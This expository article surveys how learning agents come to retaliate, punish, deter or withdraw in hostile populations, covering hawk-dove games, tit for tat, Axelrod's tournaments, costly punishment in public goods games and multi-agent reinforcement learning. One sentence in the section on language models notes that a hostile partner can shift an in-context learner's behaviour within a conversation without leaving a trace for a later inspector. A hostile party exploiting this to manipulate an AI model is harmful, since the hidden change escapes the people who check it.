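# When learning agents learn to retaliate: punishment, deterrence and self-protection in hostile populations

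## The games, the learners and the kinds of self-protection

Learning agents are people, animals or computer programs that change their behaviour in response to its results. When such an agent lives among others that gain by taking from it, it also learns how to deal with them. Evolutionary game theorists have studied this since the 1970s, using models of populations in which successful behaviour spreads. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning train several programs together in one simulated world and observe how they learn to treat each other. More recently, experimenters have had language models, the programs behind chatbots, play the same games. Some agents learn to fight back and others learn to keep out of the way, depending on the game's rewards, how the agents learn and who else is there.

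Suppose two agents pick fruit from the same tree every day and normally take half each, but today one of them took everything. Tomorrow the other could take the whole crop. It could spend part of the day spoiling the thief's store of fruit, which would leave it with less fruit of its own. It could disable the thief before picking starts. It could also find another tree, or keep coming and make do with whatever the thief leaves. Animals do several of these things. *Human and nonhuman norms* lists physical retaliation, signals of displeasure and withdrawal among the responses of wronged animals, and notes that captive chimpanzees will punish others that steal from them.

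### Five responses to an attack

Grabbing the crop in return is *retaliation*, which means harming another agent, or withholding cooperation from it, because of what it did earlier. An agent that robs everyone is not retaliating, and an experimenter can tell the difference only by checking how the agent treats co-players that have not harmed it. *Deterrence* occurs when would-be attackers hold off because they expect retaliation. It is a property of the attacker's *policy*, the rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it has observed.

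Spoiling the thief's store is *costly punishment*, which means giving up some of one's own payoff to reduce another agent's, as an action separate from refusing to cooperate. The well-known definition by the biologists Clutton-Brock and Parker also requires that the cheat afterwards behaves more cooperatively towards the punisher. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, reviewed the experiments on people and found that this improvement often doesn't occur and that punishment frequently provokes retaliation. It therefore seems better to define punishment by the act and treat its effect as an empirical question. This definition also covers *antisocial punishment*, which is aimed at agents that cooperated.

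*Pre-emption* means harming another agent before it attacks, expecting that it will. After a theft, this motive mixes with retaliation, so the clearest evidence comes from agents that nobody has attacked yet. Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi (2017), in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*, gave 176 Japanese students 1,000 yen each and paired them off, with a button in front of each student for 30 seconds. If neither pressed, both kept the money. The first to press paid 100 yen, cost the partner 500 and left the partner unable to strike back. About 19% pressed. The study set out to replicate an earlier experiment that had larger stakes. In that experiment, almost half of the participants pressed when both had a working button, but only one of 26 did when the partner could not attack, a difference explained by fear of attack rather than spite.

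*Withdrawal* is protecting oneself by leaving, refusing to interact or giving way, without harming the other agent. *Submission* is the form of withdrawal in which the agent stays and gives up whatever is in dispute. *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior* counts an employee who resigns to avoid dismissal as a case of pre-emption, but this is better described as withdrawal, since resigning need not harm the employer. Withdrawal is harder to distinguish from retaliation, because walking away from a cheat also deprives the cheat of something. A rough test is whether the response leaves the cheat worse off than if the two agents had never met. Staying to fight usually does, while leaving returns the cheat to that baseline.

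Raihani and Bshary suspect that laboratory games produce so much punishment partly because the players can do little else. Outside the laboratory, people often withhold help from an offender or move away. If an experiment gives agents no way to leave, researchers cannot tell whether an agent has learned to prefer punishment or punishes only because it cannot leave.

### The games

Most of the evidence comes from a few simple games. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. If only one defects, the defector receives the temptation payoff T = 5 and the other player receives the "sucker's payoff" S = 0. If both cooperate, each receives R = 3, and if both defect, each receives P = 1. A player earns more by defecting whether the other cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0), yet both earn less when both defect than when both cooperate.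 The usual definition also requires R to exceed the average of T and S, here 2.5, so that players cannot do better than mutual cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

Players cannot retaliate in a game with a single round. In the repeated game, another round follows with fixed probability δ, so the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. At δ = 0.9 that is ten rounds, in which two players who always cooperate earn 30 points each on average, and two who always defect earn 10 each. Nobody knows which round will be the last, so the other player may always get a chance to punish a defection. Strategies can also depend on earlier moves. Tit for tat, for example, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

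Two changes to the payoffs allow for the quieter responses, leaving and submitting. *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (2025) adds an exit. If either player takes it, both receive a fixed amount between R and P, for example 2 with the numbers above. Leaving is then better than mutual defection but worse than mutual cooperation. The other change turns the dilemma into *Chicken*, in which mutual defection is the worst outcome. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) used this game to study submission in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*.

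| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken (Rachum and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent attacks and the other yields (T) | 5 | 5 |
| Neither attacks (R) | 3 | 0 |
| Both attack (P) | 1 | −10 |
| The agent yields and the other attacks (S) | 0 | −2 |

When a co-player is certain to attack, the best response is to fight back in the prisoner's dilemma, which earns 1 instead of 0, but to yield in Chicken, which loses 2 instead of 10. Rachum and colleagues trained 300 populations of six agents to play Chicken in random pairs. Each agent could see only which opponent it faced. The agents formed stable pecking orders, in which one member of a pair regularly attacked and the other regularly gave way. The 300 populations produced 248 different orders, so which agent submitted to which depended largely on chance during training.

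Larger groups usually play the *public goods game*. In the version that *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* describes, four players hold 20 units each and decide how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally, so every unit put in returns 0.4 to each player, including those who contributed nothing. If all four contribute everything, they end with 32 each. If one contributes nothing and the other three contribute everything, the free rider ends with 44 and the others with 24 each.

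Many versions then let players pay to punish. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* used the same stakes, and each unit spent on punishing removed 10% of the target's earnings. If the three contributors spend one unit each, the free rider's earnings drop from 44 to 30.8, and contributing would have earned more. If only two of them pay, the free rider keeps 35.2, still more than by contributing. Each contributor would like the others to do the punishing, so punishment is itself a public good.

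### Three ways behaviour changes

In evolutionary models, no individual has to learn anything. Each member of a population has a strategy, meets others at random and collects payoffs. Strategies that earn more than the average take a larger share of the next generation, through offspring or imitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) derives the standard equation for this process, the *replicator dynamics*, as dp/dt = p(F − M)/M, where p is the share of cooperators, F is their average payoff and M is the average for everyone. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma above, cooperators average 3p and defectors 1 + 4p, so defectors lead by 1 + p in every mixture. If the game is the population's only source of income, a 90% share of cooperators falls to about 84% after one generation and keeps falling until almost none are left.

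The companion idea is the *evolutionarily stable strategy*, one that a small number of newcomers cannot displace. A strategy S is stable if, for every alternative, S earns more against S than the alternative does. If the two earn the same against S, then S must earn more against the alternative than the alternative earns against itself. Always defecting is stable in the one-round game because a defector earns 1 against defectors and a cooperator earns 0. Equivalently, a strategy is stable if any group of newcomers does worse than the residents when its share of the population is below some threshold, so a larger group may still displace them.

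Evolution can also produce a stable mixture of aggressive and peaceful play. In the Hawk-Dove game, a close relative of Chicken, two animals contest a prize of value V, and the loser of a fight suffers an injury of size C, which is larger than V. The stable proportion of aggressive play is V/C. If V is 2 and C is 10, a fifth of the moves are attacks, and an animal would gain nothing by attacking more or less often.

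*Reinforcement learning* works inside a single agent, which tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards whatever has paid. In *Q-learning* the agent keeps a table with a score Q for each action a in each situation s, and usually picks the action with the highest score. After each move it revises one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward just received, and the last term is the best score available in the new situation s′. The learning rate α sets how much new experience overwrites old, and the discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, set α at 0.1 and γ at 0.9. Suppose an agent with these values scores cooperation at 10, cooperates, gets robbed (r = 0) and lands in a situation whose best score is 8. Its score for cooperation falls only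 to 9.72, so one theft hardly affects its behaviour, though a run of thefts will make the agent stop cooperating.

Zhao and colleagues placed 10,000 of these learners on a grid, each playing its four neighbours. Before the researchers introduced punishment, about 47% of the players cooperated, whereas the replicator equation predicts none. The learning rule is one difference, but grid players also meet the same neighbours repeatedly, and the temptation to defect was slight, since a player scored 1.1 for exploiting a cooperator and 1 for cooperating with it.

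*Policy gradient* methods usually use a neural network as the policy instead of keeping a table. The network gives each action a probability. After a batch of play, the algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that actions followed by better rewards than expected become more likely and the rest less likely. Rachum and colleagues used such a method. In their basic form, Q-learning and policy gradient both produce a *naive learner*, an agent that improves its own reward and treats other agents as a fixed part of the environment.

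Language models add a third route, *in-context adaptation*, in which a model's behaviour changes because of what it has seen in the current interaction, even if its weights stay frozen after training. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) produced a small-scale version in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. They trained networks that read the whole history of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma against fixed strategies drawn at random. Within a single game, the trained agents worked out which strategy they were facing and how best to answer it. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) does something similar for negotiation. It shows a language model the record of past talks and has it imitate the opponent, because retraining the model after every encounter would take too much data and computing. *TextCraft* (2026), a strategy-game benchmark,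 tests whether models can improve from their own past games in this way.

This kind of learning is fast, but the agent loses it when it no longer has the record, unless someone supplies the record again. A hostile partner can therefore change such an agent's behavior within one conversation, and an inspector who then starts a new conversation may find no trace of the change.

### Why other learners move the target

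The convergence proofs for single-agent reinforcement learning assume a *stationary* environment, where the same action in the same situation yields the same rewards on average. Other learners break this assumption. If a co-player cooperates nine times in ten, cooperating with it earns 2.7 points a round on average, but if it learns to defect nine times in ten, cooperating earns 0.3. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that an agent's expected return can change in this way even when its own policy and the rules of the game stay the same. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) treats this *non-stationarity* as the difference between learning among other learners and learning alone, where an agent need only find one fixed best strategy. The effect is stronger the less agents know about one another's policies, according to *A Modular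 Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026).

Sometimes the learners never settle. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, in which one player favours paper, the other learns scissors, the first switches to rock, and the cycle continues. In other cases, they settle on a bad outcome. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, report that independently trained agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma kept defecting. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that independent learners, which ignore the other agents' learning, can still perform acceptably in practice, although they have no theoretical guarantee of convergence.

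An agent whose retaliation deters attacks no longer gets the experience that taught it to retaliate. If the habit then fades, or if its co-players try attacking again, the learning has to start over.

### Hostility as a share and a rule

A *hostile population* is a set of co-players of whom a large share attack, defect or exploit whenever they benefit from it. The share needs to be stated because the best response depends on it. In one-round prisoner's dilemmas with strangers, where leaving gives a payoff of 2, a cooperator should stay only while fewer than a third of the others defect, because above that share it averages less than 2. An agent willing to exploit others does better to stay until more than three quarters of them defect.

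The button experiments also have a threshold. If each player is equally likely to be first when both press, pressing in the game of Mifune and colleagues earned more than not pressing only when the partner's chance of pressing was above one in three. Since 19% pressed, an attack lost money on average. The earlier experiment had higher stakes, which lower the threshold to about 18%. Almost half pressed, so the frightened players were right to fear an attack, although it was their own attacks that made the population dangerous.

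The rule that co-players follow matters as much as how many of them defect. Two populations may each contain 40% defectors, but in one they defect whatever the agent does, while in the other they defect only against agents that tolerate it. Retaliation can deter defection only in the second population, though it can still limit the damage in the first.

A description of the *training pool*, the set of co-players an agent meets while it is learning, should also state how often those co-players defect and whether they defect because it pays. In the main experiment of Weis and colleagues, each agent played half its games against another learner and half against fixed strategies drawn at random. The fixed strategies defected about half the time, but not because defecting paid, so the pool contained plenty of defection but little hostility in the strict sense. Agents trained in this pool came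 to cooperate with one another. Agents that trained only against another learner ended in mutual defection, and so did agents that trained in the mixed pool but were given a description of each opponent at the start of the game.

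## When hitting back pays

Male snakes of many species wrestle over mates without using their fangs, and mule deer stop attacking when a rival turns its unprotected side. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) found that such restraint can benefit the individual fighter, mainly because an animal that attacks without limit does badly when its opponents retaliate. Biologists had previously explained the restraint as a benefit to the species.

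In the simulated contests, two animals took turns to fight harmlessly, fight dangerously or retreat. Each dangerous move had a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent. An animal gained 60 points for winning and up to 20 for the time saved by a quick contest, and lost 100 for a serious injury and 2 for a scratch. A "mouse" fled from any dangerous move, and a "hawk" made only dangerous moves. A "bully" attacked first but fled if its opponent struck twice. A "retaliator" fought harmlessly until attacked and then struck back. A "prober-retaliator" did the same but occasionally attacked unprovoked, and kept attacking if the opponent did not strike back.

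Over 2,000 contests per pairing, retaliators averaged 29.0 points against one another, while a hawk among them averaged −18.1. Retaliation therefore kept hawks out of a population of retaliators. Against a hawk, however, the retaliator had the worst score of all five strategies. It averaged −22.3, compared with −19.5 for another hawk, 4.9 for a bully and 19.5 for a mouse, which did best by running away.

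### Hawks, doves and retaliators

A smaller game shows where this split comes from. It adds retaliators to the Hawk-Dove game, with a prize worth V = 2 and an injury costing C = 4. Hawks always fight. Doves share the prize with peaceful opponents and give way to hawks. Retaliators behave like doves until someone attacks, and then fight like hawks. Each side wins half of the fights, so a fight is worth (V − C)/2 = −1 on average. The anthropologist James Holland Jones (2008), in the lecture notes *Evolutionary Game Theory*, gives the payoffs in general form:

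| Payoff to | Against a hawk | Against a dove | Against a retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 = −1 | V = 2 | (V − C)/2 = −1 |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 = 1 | V/2 = 1 |
| Retaliator | (V − C)/2 = −1 | V/2 = 1 | V/2 = 1 |

Hawks cannot invade a population of retaliators. When a share h of the population is hawks and the rest are retaliators, a hawk earns −1 in every encounter, while a retaliator averages 1 − 2h, which is higher unless everyone is a hawk.

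Doves are a bigger problem for retaliators. Doves and retaliators earn the same against doves and against retaliators, but against a hawk a dove gets 0 and a retaliator gets −1. If hawks make up a share h of the population, doves therefore earn h more on average than retaliators. Even in a population made up only of hawks, a lone retaliator would do better to retreat. Retaliators bear the losses that keep the number of hawks down, and doves benefit too, which makes retaliation a public good here, like costly punishment in the public goods game.

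Once the hawks are gone, doves and retaliators both earn 1, so only chance changes their proportions. If d is the share of doves, a newly arrived hawk earns 2d − (1 − d) = 3d − 1, which exceeds 1 when doves make up more than two thirds of the population. Retaliators can therefore protect the population even as a minority, as long as they make up at least a third of it.

The starting mixture can decide the outcome. When Jones ran the replicator equation starting with equal shares of hawks, doves and retaliators, the retaliators disappeared and the population settled at two thirds doves and one third hawks. From another starting mixture, the hawks disappeared, leaving 69% retaliators and 31% doves. Retaliators decline relative to doves as long as any hawks remain, so they survive only if they eliminate the hawks before becoming too rare themselves.

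Maynard Smith and Price called the retaliator evolutionarily stable, though they noted that a mouse does as well against a retaliator as another retaliator does. The formal definition later in the same paper requires more than a tie, so the textbook chapter *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies* classes the retaliator in the three-strategy game as only neutrally stable. In *Population Dynamics from Game Theory*, Zeeman found that the retaliator was a weak attractor (a state to which nearby populations return) in a four-strategy version that includes bullies, because slight changes in the payoffs could redirect the population. When Zeeman adjusted the game to remove this fragility, both the retaliator and a mixture of hawks and bullies became proper attractors.

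The 1973 payoffs also allow a stable mix of aggressive types. In a population of about 58% hawks and 42% bullies, both types average 20.4 points, while a mouse would average 19.5, a prober-retaliator 13.6 and a retaliator 11.4. A population can therefore settle into aggression as securely as into armed peace, and the first agents to retaliate in an aggressive population would do worst.

### Being recognised

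So far the hawks have attacked everyone. Yet a hawk that attacks a retaliator loses 1 on average and would have gained 1 by sharing, so it would do better if it could recognise retaliators. Suppose it does so with probability q and then shares. In a meeting with a hawk, the retaliator now averages

q(V/2) + (1 − q)(V − C)/2 = q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

Retreating still earns 0. Retaliation is better when q exceeds 1 − V/C, which is one half with these numbers. This threshold rises as injuries become more severe. If an injury subtracted 10 instead of 4, hawks would have to recognise retaliators more than 80% of the time for retaliation to be better.

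For retaliation to pay better than retreat, hawks must be able to tell defenders that will fight back from those that won't. If hawks mistake a dove for a retaliator with probability b, the dove gets half the prize when they make that mistake and runs away when they don't, so it averages b and never gets hurt. Retaliation then beats retreat only when q exceeds (1 + b)/2. If hawks cannot tell the two apart, b equals q, and the dove does better than the retaliator unless hawks always hold off.

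Some animals bluff. *Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games* (American Scientist, 1998) describes mantis shrimps that cannot fight after moulting, yet threaten intruders more often than healthy residents do and often drive off much stronger ones. Maynard Smith and Price give musth in male elephants as a possible example of a signal that is hard to fake. During these periods of reckless aggression, a dark fluid runs down the elephant's face, and other elephants keep away.

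Recognition also helps hawks avoid fights that would lower their payoff. At q = 0.75, a hawk averages 0.5 against retaliators instead of −1. Hawks can then invade once doves make up a third of the population, instead of two thirds. But retaliators now earn more than doves whenever hawks are present, so an invasion also increases the retaliators' share of the peaceful population.

Hawks can learn who retaliates through reputation. In the simulations in *Cooperation Via Intimidation* (Patrzyk and Takáč, 2017), reputations for toughness deterred attacks. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* (Berger and De Silva, 2021) found that deterrence could evolve even when learning a defender's last action reduced an attacker's payoff.

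### Tit for tat among defectors

Two agents that meet repeatedly can learn about each other directly. The prospect of further rounds, which Axelrod (2000) calls the "shadow of the future", lets even selfish players benefit from cooperating. Tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, is the simplest way to combine cooperation with retaliation.

Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an average of ten rounds. Two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each. Against a player that always defects, tit for tat gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, a total of 9. The defector gets 5 and then nine 1s, a total of 14. Two defectors earn 10 each. If a share x of the population plays tit for tat, the rest always defect and pairs form at random, the averages are:

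- Tit for tat: 30x + 9(1 − x) = 9 + 21x
- Always defect: 14x + 10(1 − x) = 10 + 4x

Tit for tat earns more than defection when 17x > 1, so its share of the population, x, must exceed 1/17, or about 6%. Retaliation can therefore be the better strategy even when 94% of the population is hostile. Against a defector, a tit-for-tat player earns one point less than another defector would, because it trusts a stranger once, and retaliating keeps that loss from growing. Against another tit-for-tat player, it earns 16 points more than a defector would.

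The threshold is higher when games are shorter. For an average of n rounds it is 1/(2n − 3), or one seventh for five rounds and one third for three. With an average of two rounds, tit for tat cannot come out ahead at any share, because it has too little time to recover the loss from the first round.

Clustering lowers the share of tit-for-tat players needed for them to outscore defectors. If they are a tiny minority but play a share p of their games with each other, they average 9 + 21p points per game, while the defectors around them average 10. They do better when p exceeds 1/21, or about 5%, however rare they are in the population. *The Evolution of Cooperation in a Lattice-Structured Population* (1997) studies players on a grid who meet only their nearest neighbours. On a square grid with four neighbours each, two adjacent tit-for-tat players surrounded by defectors would each average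 14.25 points per game. A defector beside one of them would average 11, and one further away 10.

The calculation assumes that everyone who isn't a defector retaliates. If the others cooperate unconditionally, a defector earns 50 points against each of them over ten rounds, while a tit-for-tat player earns 30. Defection then earns more whatever the mix of defectors and unconditional cooperators, just as hawks do well when doves are common.

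### Mistakes and feuds

Tit for tat handles accidents badly. Suppose two players have been cooperating when one defects by mistake, or the other misreads a cooperative move as a defection. The other player retaliates in the next round. Its partner, which is cooperating by then, treats the retaliation as a new offence and retaliates in turn. The table shows three pairs of players after the second player in each defects by mistake in round 2. C stands for cooperation and D for defection, with the first player's move on the left.

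| Round | Tit for tat | Generous tit for tat | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C C | C C | C C |
| 2 (mistake) | C D | C D | C D |
| 3 | D C | D C | D D |
| 4 | C D | C C | C C |
| 5 | D C | C C | C C |
| 6 | C D | C C | C C |

The tit-for-tat players now take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Only another mistake can end the feud. If the player whose turn it is to retaliate cooperates by accident, both go back to cooperating. If the other player defects by accident, both keep defecting and earn 1 point a round. When mistakes are rare but the game is very long, the pair spends a quarter of its time cooperating, half feuding and a quarter in mutual defection, for an average of 2.25 points a round. Making mistakes rarer does not change this average, because it lengthens the spells of cooperation, feuding and mutual defection in the same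 proportion.

*Generous tit for tat* cooperates after the other player cooperates and, with probability g, after the other player defects. In the table, the second player forgives the retaliation of round 3, which ends the feud. If g is one quarter, a mistake leads to an average of three retaliatory moves, provided the game goes on long enough.

Generosity has a limit, because the strategy must still deter deliberate defection. A player that defects once gains 2 points immediately. There is a 90% chance that another round follows, in which its partner retaliates with probability 1 − g and the player loses 3 points. The expected loss, 2.7(1 − g), is greater than the 2-point gain only if g is below about 0.26.

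Even within this limit, forgiving players do poorly against defectors. At g = 0.25, an unconditional defector earns 23 points over ten rounds against a generous player, compared with 14 against tit for tat. The generous player earns 6.75, while tit for tat earns 9. In a population of only these generous players and defectors, the generous players outscore the defectors only when they make up more than about 32% of the population, over five times the threshold for tit for tat. A population may therefore need strict retaliators to get cooperation started, and do better with forgiving ones afterwards. The mathematical biologist Martin Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund observed this succession in the early 1990s, in simulations where players sometimes made mistakes.

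*Win-stay, lose-shift*, which Nowak and Sigmund also studied, repeats its last move if that move earned 3 or 5 points and switches if it earned 0 or 1. After the mistake in the table, the victim earns 0 and switches to defection, while the offender earns 5 and keeps defecting. Both then earn 1, so both switch back to cooperation. This recovery takes one round of mutual defection and does not depend on chance. The strategy also keeps exploiting an unconditional cooperator after an accidental defection goes unanswered, which stops such cooperators from multiplying and attracting defectors.

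Win-stay, lose-shift is a poor defence, though. Against a constant defector it keeps switching back to cooperation and earns about 4.7 points in ten rounds, roughly half of what tit for tat gets. The defector earns about 31, slightly more than the 30 that two win-stay, lose-shift players each earn by cooperating with each other. With these payoffs, a few defectors could invade a population of win-stay, lose-shift players.

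### What Axelrod's tournaments showed

Much of tit for tat's reputation comes from two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980. Axelrod invited people to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, had every program play every other, and ranked them by total score. Tit for tat was the simplest program submitted, and it won both times. The usual explanation is that it never defected first, retaliated immediately, forgave after retaliating once, and was easy to understand.

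Tit for tat cannot outscore its partner in any single match, because it never defects more often than the partner does. Extortion strategies, by contrast, secure the larger share. Tit for tat won on total score because it got so many different programs to cooperate. It would never have won a match in a contest that eliminated the lower scorer of each pair.

The success of retaliation also depended on the other entrants. Of the 62 programs in the second tournament, 39 were never the first to defect, so a retaliator had plenty of peaceful partners. Tit for two tats, a more forgiving program, would have beaten tit for tat in the first tournament, but it finished 24th when someone entered it in the second, because other entrants had written programs to exploit forgiveness. Exploiting others also failed in the long run. When Axelrod simulated later generations in which successful programs became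 more common, the best of the exploitative programs grew for about 200 generations, then died out after the programs it exploited had disappeared.

Later work qualified the claim that tit for tat is stable once established. Axelrod tested only whether a newcomer could earn more than the residents. Unconditional cooperators earn the same 30 points as the residents, so they can spread by chance. Once they exceed four ninths of the population, a defector averages more than 30 points and can invade. Doves create this weakness for retaliators even when no one makes a mistake.

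### The best reply to each population

All these comparisons leave out the option of walking away. Suppose either player can end the relationship for good, after which both earn 2 points in each remaining round. An agent that cooperates until its partner defects and then leaves would earn 18 points against a constant defector, twice as much as tit for tat. Leaving also deters defection, though less strongly than tit for tat does, because a defector earns 23 points against this agent, compared with 14 against tit for tat and 30 for cooperating throughout.

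The next table gives the average score over ten rounds for four ways of treating four populations. "Testers" follow a program from Axelrod's second tournament. They defect in the first round, and if the partner hits back, they cooperate and then play tit for tat. If the partner doesn't hit back, they soon start defecting every other round.

| Population | Always defect | Tit for tat | Leave after a defection | Leave at once |
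|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% constant defectors, 10% tit for tat | 10.4 | 11.1 | 19.2 | **20** |
| 40% constant defectors, 60% tit for tat | 12.4 | 21.6 | **25.2** | 20 |
| 40% testers, 60% tit for tat | 13.8 | **29.5** | 25.2 | 20 |
| 40% constant defectors, 60% unconditional cooperators | **34.0** | 21.6 | 25.2 | 20 |

Retaliation is the best of the four strategies only among the testers. Testers cooperate again when they are hit, so an agent that hits back regains a partner it would lose by leaving. Constant defectors never respond, so hitting them only limits the damage, and leaving limits it more. If nobody can leave, tit for tat is also the best remaining strategy in the first two populations.

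Unconditional cooperators make aggression the best reply, and a small number of them are enough to make occasional attacks worthwhile. In the 1973 simulation, prober-retaliators did better than plain retaliators once mice, the unconditional cooperators, made up more than 7% of the population. Maynard Smith and Price point out that real populations always contain young, old, sick or injured animals that have to behave like mice.

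Aggression can also be the best reply to other aggressors. In the hawk and dove game, this happens when the prize (V) outweighs the injury (C). With V = 6 and C = 4, a fight between hawks is worth 1 on average to each, while retreating earns nothing. In the simulation, hawks became stable when the chance that a single dangerous move would cause serious injury rose from 10% to 90%, because whoever struck first usually won and a retaliator rarely got the chance to strike back.

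Hawks also did best when retreating unhurt scored as low as a serious injury. Maynard Smith and Price compare this to a species whose members fight only once in their lives, with all their offspring depending on the result. In the original game, retreating scored 0 because the loser could expect other chances to mate. *Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games* reaches a similar result for animals searching for a place to breed. When few survive from one period to the next, always fighting is the only stable strategy, because an animal that gives way will probably die before it finds another site. Strategies that involve sometimes giving way become stable when more animals survive. The Mexican spider *Oecobius civitas* appears to follow one of these strategies, since the owner of a hiding place leaves to look for another when an intruder enters.

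## Costly punishment, reputation and feuds in evolving populations

Tit for tat works in pairs because only the offender suffers when its partner defects in return. In a larger group, an agent that retaliates by no longer contributing also hurts everyone who was cooperating. Costly punishment lets an agent single out the offender, but it is itself a public good, because the group benefits from it while the punisher gives up some of its own payoff to provide it.

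### Who pays for the punishing

Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007), in *Via Freedom to Coercion*, modelled this as a public goods game with three kinds of participant. Cooperators pay c into the pot. Punishers do the same, and afterwards also pay γ for each defector in the group. Each of these payments costs the defector a fine of β. The pot grows by a factor r before all S participants share it equally. If a group contains k contributors, of whom p are punishers, and d defectors, the payoffs are:

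- Cooperator: rck/S − c
- Punisher: rck/S − c − γd
- Defector: rck/S − βp

The next table uses their values of c = 1, r = 3, γ = 0.3 and β = 1 for groups of five.

| Group | Cooperator | Punisher | Defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cooperators, 1 defector | 1.4 | – | 2.4 |
| 2 cooperators, 2 punishers, 1 defector | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 1 punisher, 4 defectors | – | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| 3 cooperators, 2 punishers | 2 | 2 | – |

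The fines work because one fine outweighs the 0.4 that a player gains by not contributing. But in the second row, the cooperators earn 0.3 more than the punishers who protect them. Economists call such cooperators *second-order free riders* because they contribute to the public good but don't help punish defectors. If successful behaviour spreads, they replace the punishers, and then the defectors come back.

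The third row shows a second obstacle, which is that the first punisher in a population of defectors earns less than any of them. Once the defectors are gone, as in the last row, punishers and cooperators earn the same, so cooperators can multiply by chance, as doves can among retaliators.

People punish free riders, but the price affects how many do. Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, had 720 students play in groups of ten, each of which left written advice for the next. A student could contribute up to 50 cents a round, and the experimenters doubled the pot. Each punisher took 10 cents from every free rider, so free riding paid unless at least four students punished. When punishing was free, many students did it in every group that had received advice. When it cost one cent, punishing died out within a few groups in one series, then recovered to an average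 of five students in ten. Free riders who contributed nothing while few others were punishing still earned the most, by a small margin.

### The freedom to stay out

Hauert and colleagues let players decline the game and receive a fixed income of 1. Players earn 0 when everyone defects, so those who stay out spread in a population of defectors. Once most players stay out, the few who join play in small groups, where contributing is worthwhile. If only two join, each unit contributed returns 1.5 to the player who put it in. Two contributors earn 2 each, twice the income of those who stayed out, and others copy them.

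Without punishers, this only starts a cycle. As cooperators multiply, the groups grow, defecting becomes advantageous again, and defectors spread until players leave the game again. Punishers can stop the cycle because defectors cannot profitably invade a population of punishers. The table gives the percentage of time a population of 100 spent in each state when players imitated successful others and rarely experimented.

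| Version of the game | Punishers | Cooperators | Defectors | Staying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional, no punishers | – | 39 | 13 | 48 |
| Optional, with punishers | 72 | 14 | 5 | 9 |
| Optional, punishers also fine those who stay out | 40 | 24 | 8 | 28 |
| Compulsory, with punishers | 0 | 0 | 100 | – |

In the optional game, punishers arrive after players who withdrew have replaced the defectors. This spares punishers from having to invade a population of defectors, where they do worst. Punishers then disappear only if cooperators, who earn just as much, replace them by chance. A single cooperator has about a 1 in 100 chance of eventually taking over a population of 100 punishers.

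Harsher rules did not help punishers. Fining players who stayed out cut the punishers' share of the time from 72% to 40%, because it made it harder for punishers to get established. Fining cooperators who failed to punish had little effect, since punishers, cooperators and defectors were rarely all present at once. In the compulsory game, punishers prevailed only when players experimented often. Frequent experiments kept introducing new defectors, so punishers kept punishing and cooperators could not undermine them.

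This solution works only if opting out gives a higher payoff than mutual defection. Hauert and colleagues mention the climate as a public good that nobody can opt out of.

### Recovered losses and near neighbours

Punishers have less need of an exit if they recover some payoff by punishing. *Egoistic punishment outcompetes altruistic punishment in the spatial public goods game* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compares two kinds of punisher in groups of five. An "altruistic" punisher pays to destroy part of a defector's payoff. An "egoistic" punisher pays the same cost but seizes up to r/5, the defector's share of what the punisher's own contribution produced. If r is 3.5, the punisher can recover 0.7 from each defector. As long as punishing a defector costs less than that, the punisher makes a profit and earns more than a cooperator who doesn't punish.

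When anyone could meet anyone, altruistic punishers acting individually could not survive, but egoistic ones could. On a grid, egoistic punishers eliminated the defectors when the fine was high enough relative to the cost, even at a value of r too low for cooperators to survive unaided. They did so even though each fine was smaller than an altruistic punisher's. Li and colleagues compare egoistic punishers to bounty hunters. The method suits thefts, where the victim can take the goods back, but it doesn't help a victim who has been injured.

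Location can also protect punishers. *Indirect punishment can outperform direct punishment in promoting cooperation in structured populations* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2025) simulated a grid on which each player played a prisoner's dilemma with its eight neighbours and tended to imitate the more successful ones. Players earned 1 each for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. A player who exploited a cooperator gained 1.2, and the victim lost 0.2. Without punishment, cooperation disappeared. When players could fine their neighbours, losing 0.03 themselves for each fine, cooperators who punished came to dominate once the fine exceeded 0.12, and a fine of 0.26 eliminated defection.

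Punishers survive on the grid by forming clusters. Those inside a cluster have nobody to punish, and a defector at its edge faces fines from several punishers at once. Cooperators who don't punish lack this protection, so defectors invade them easily.

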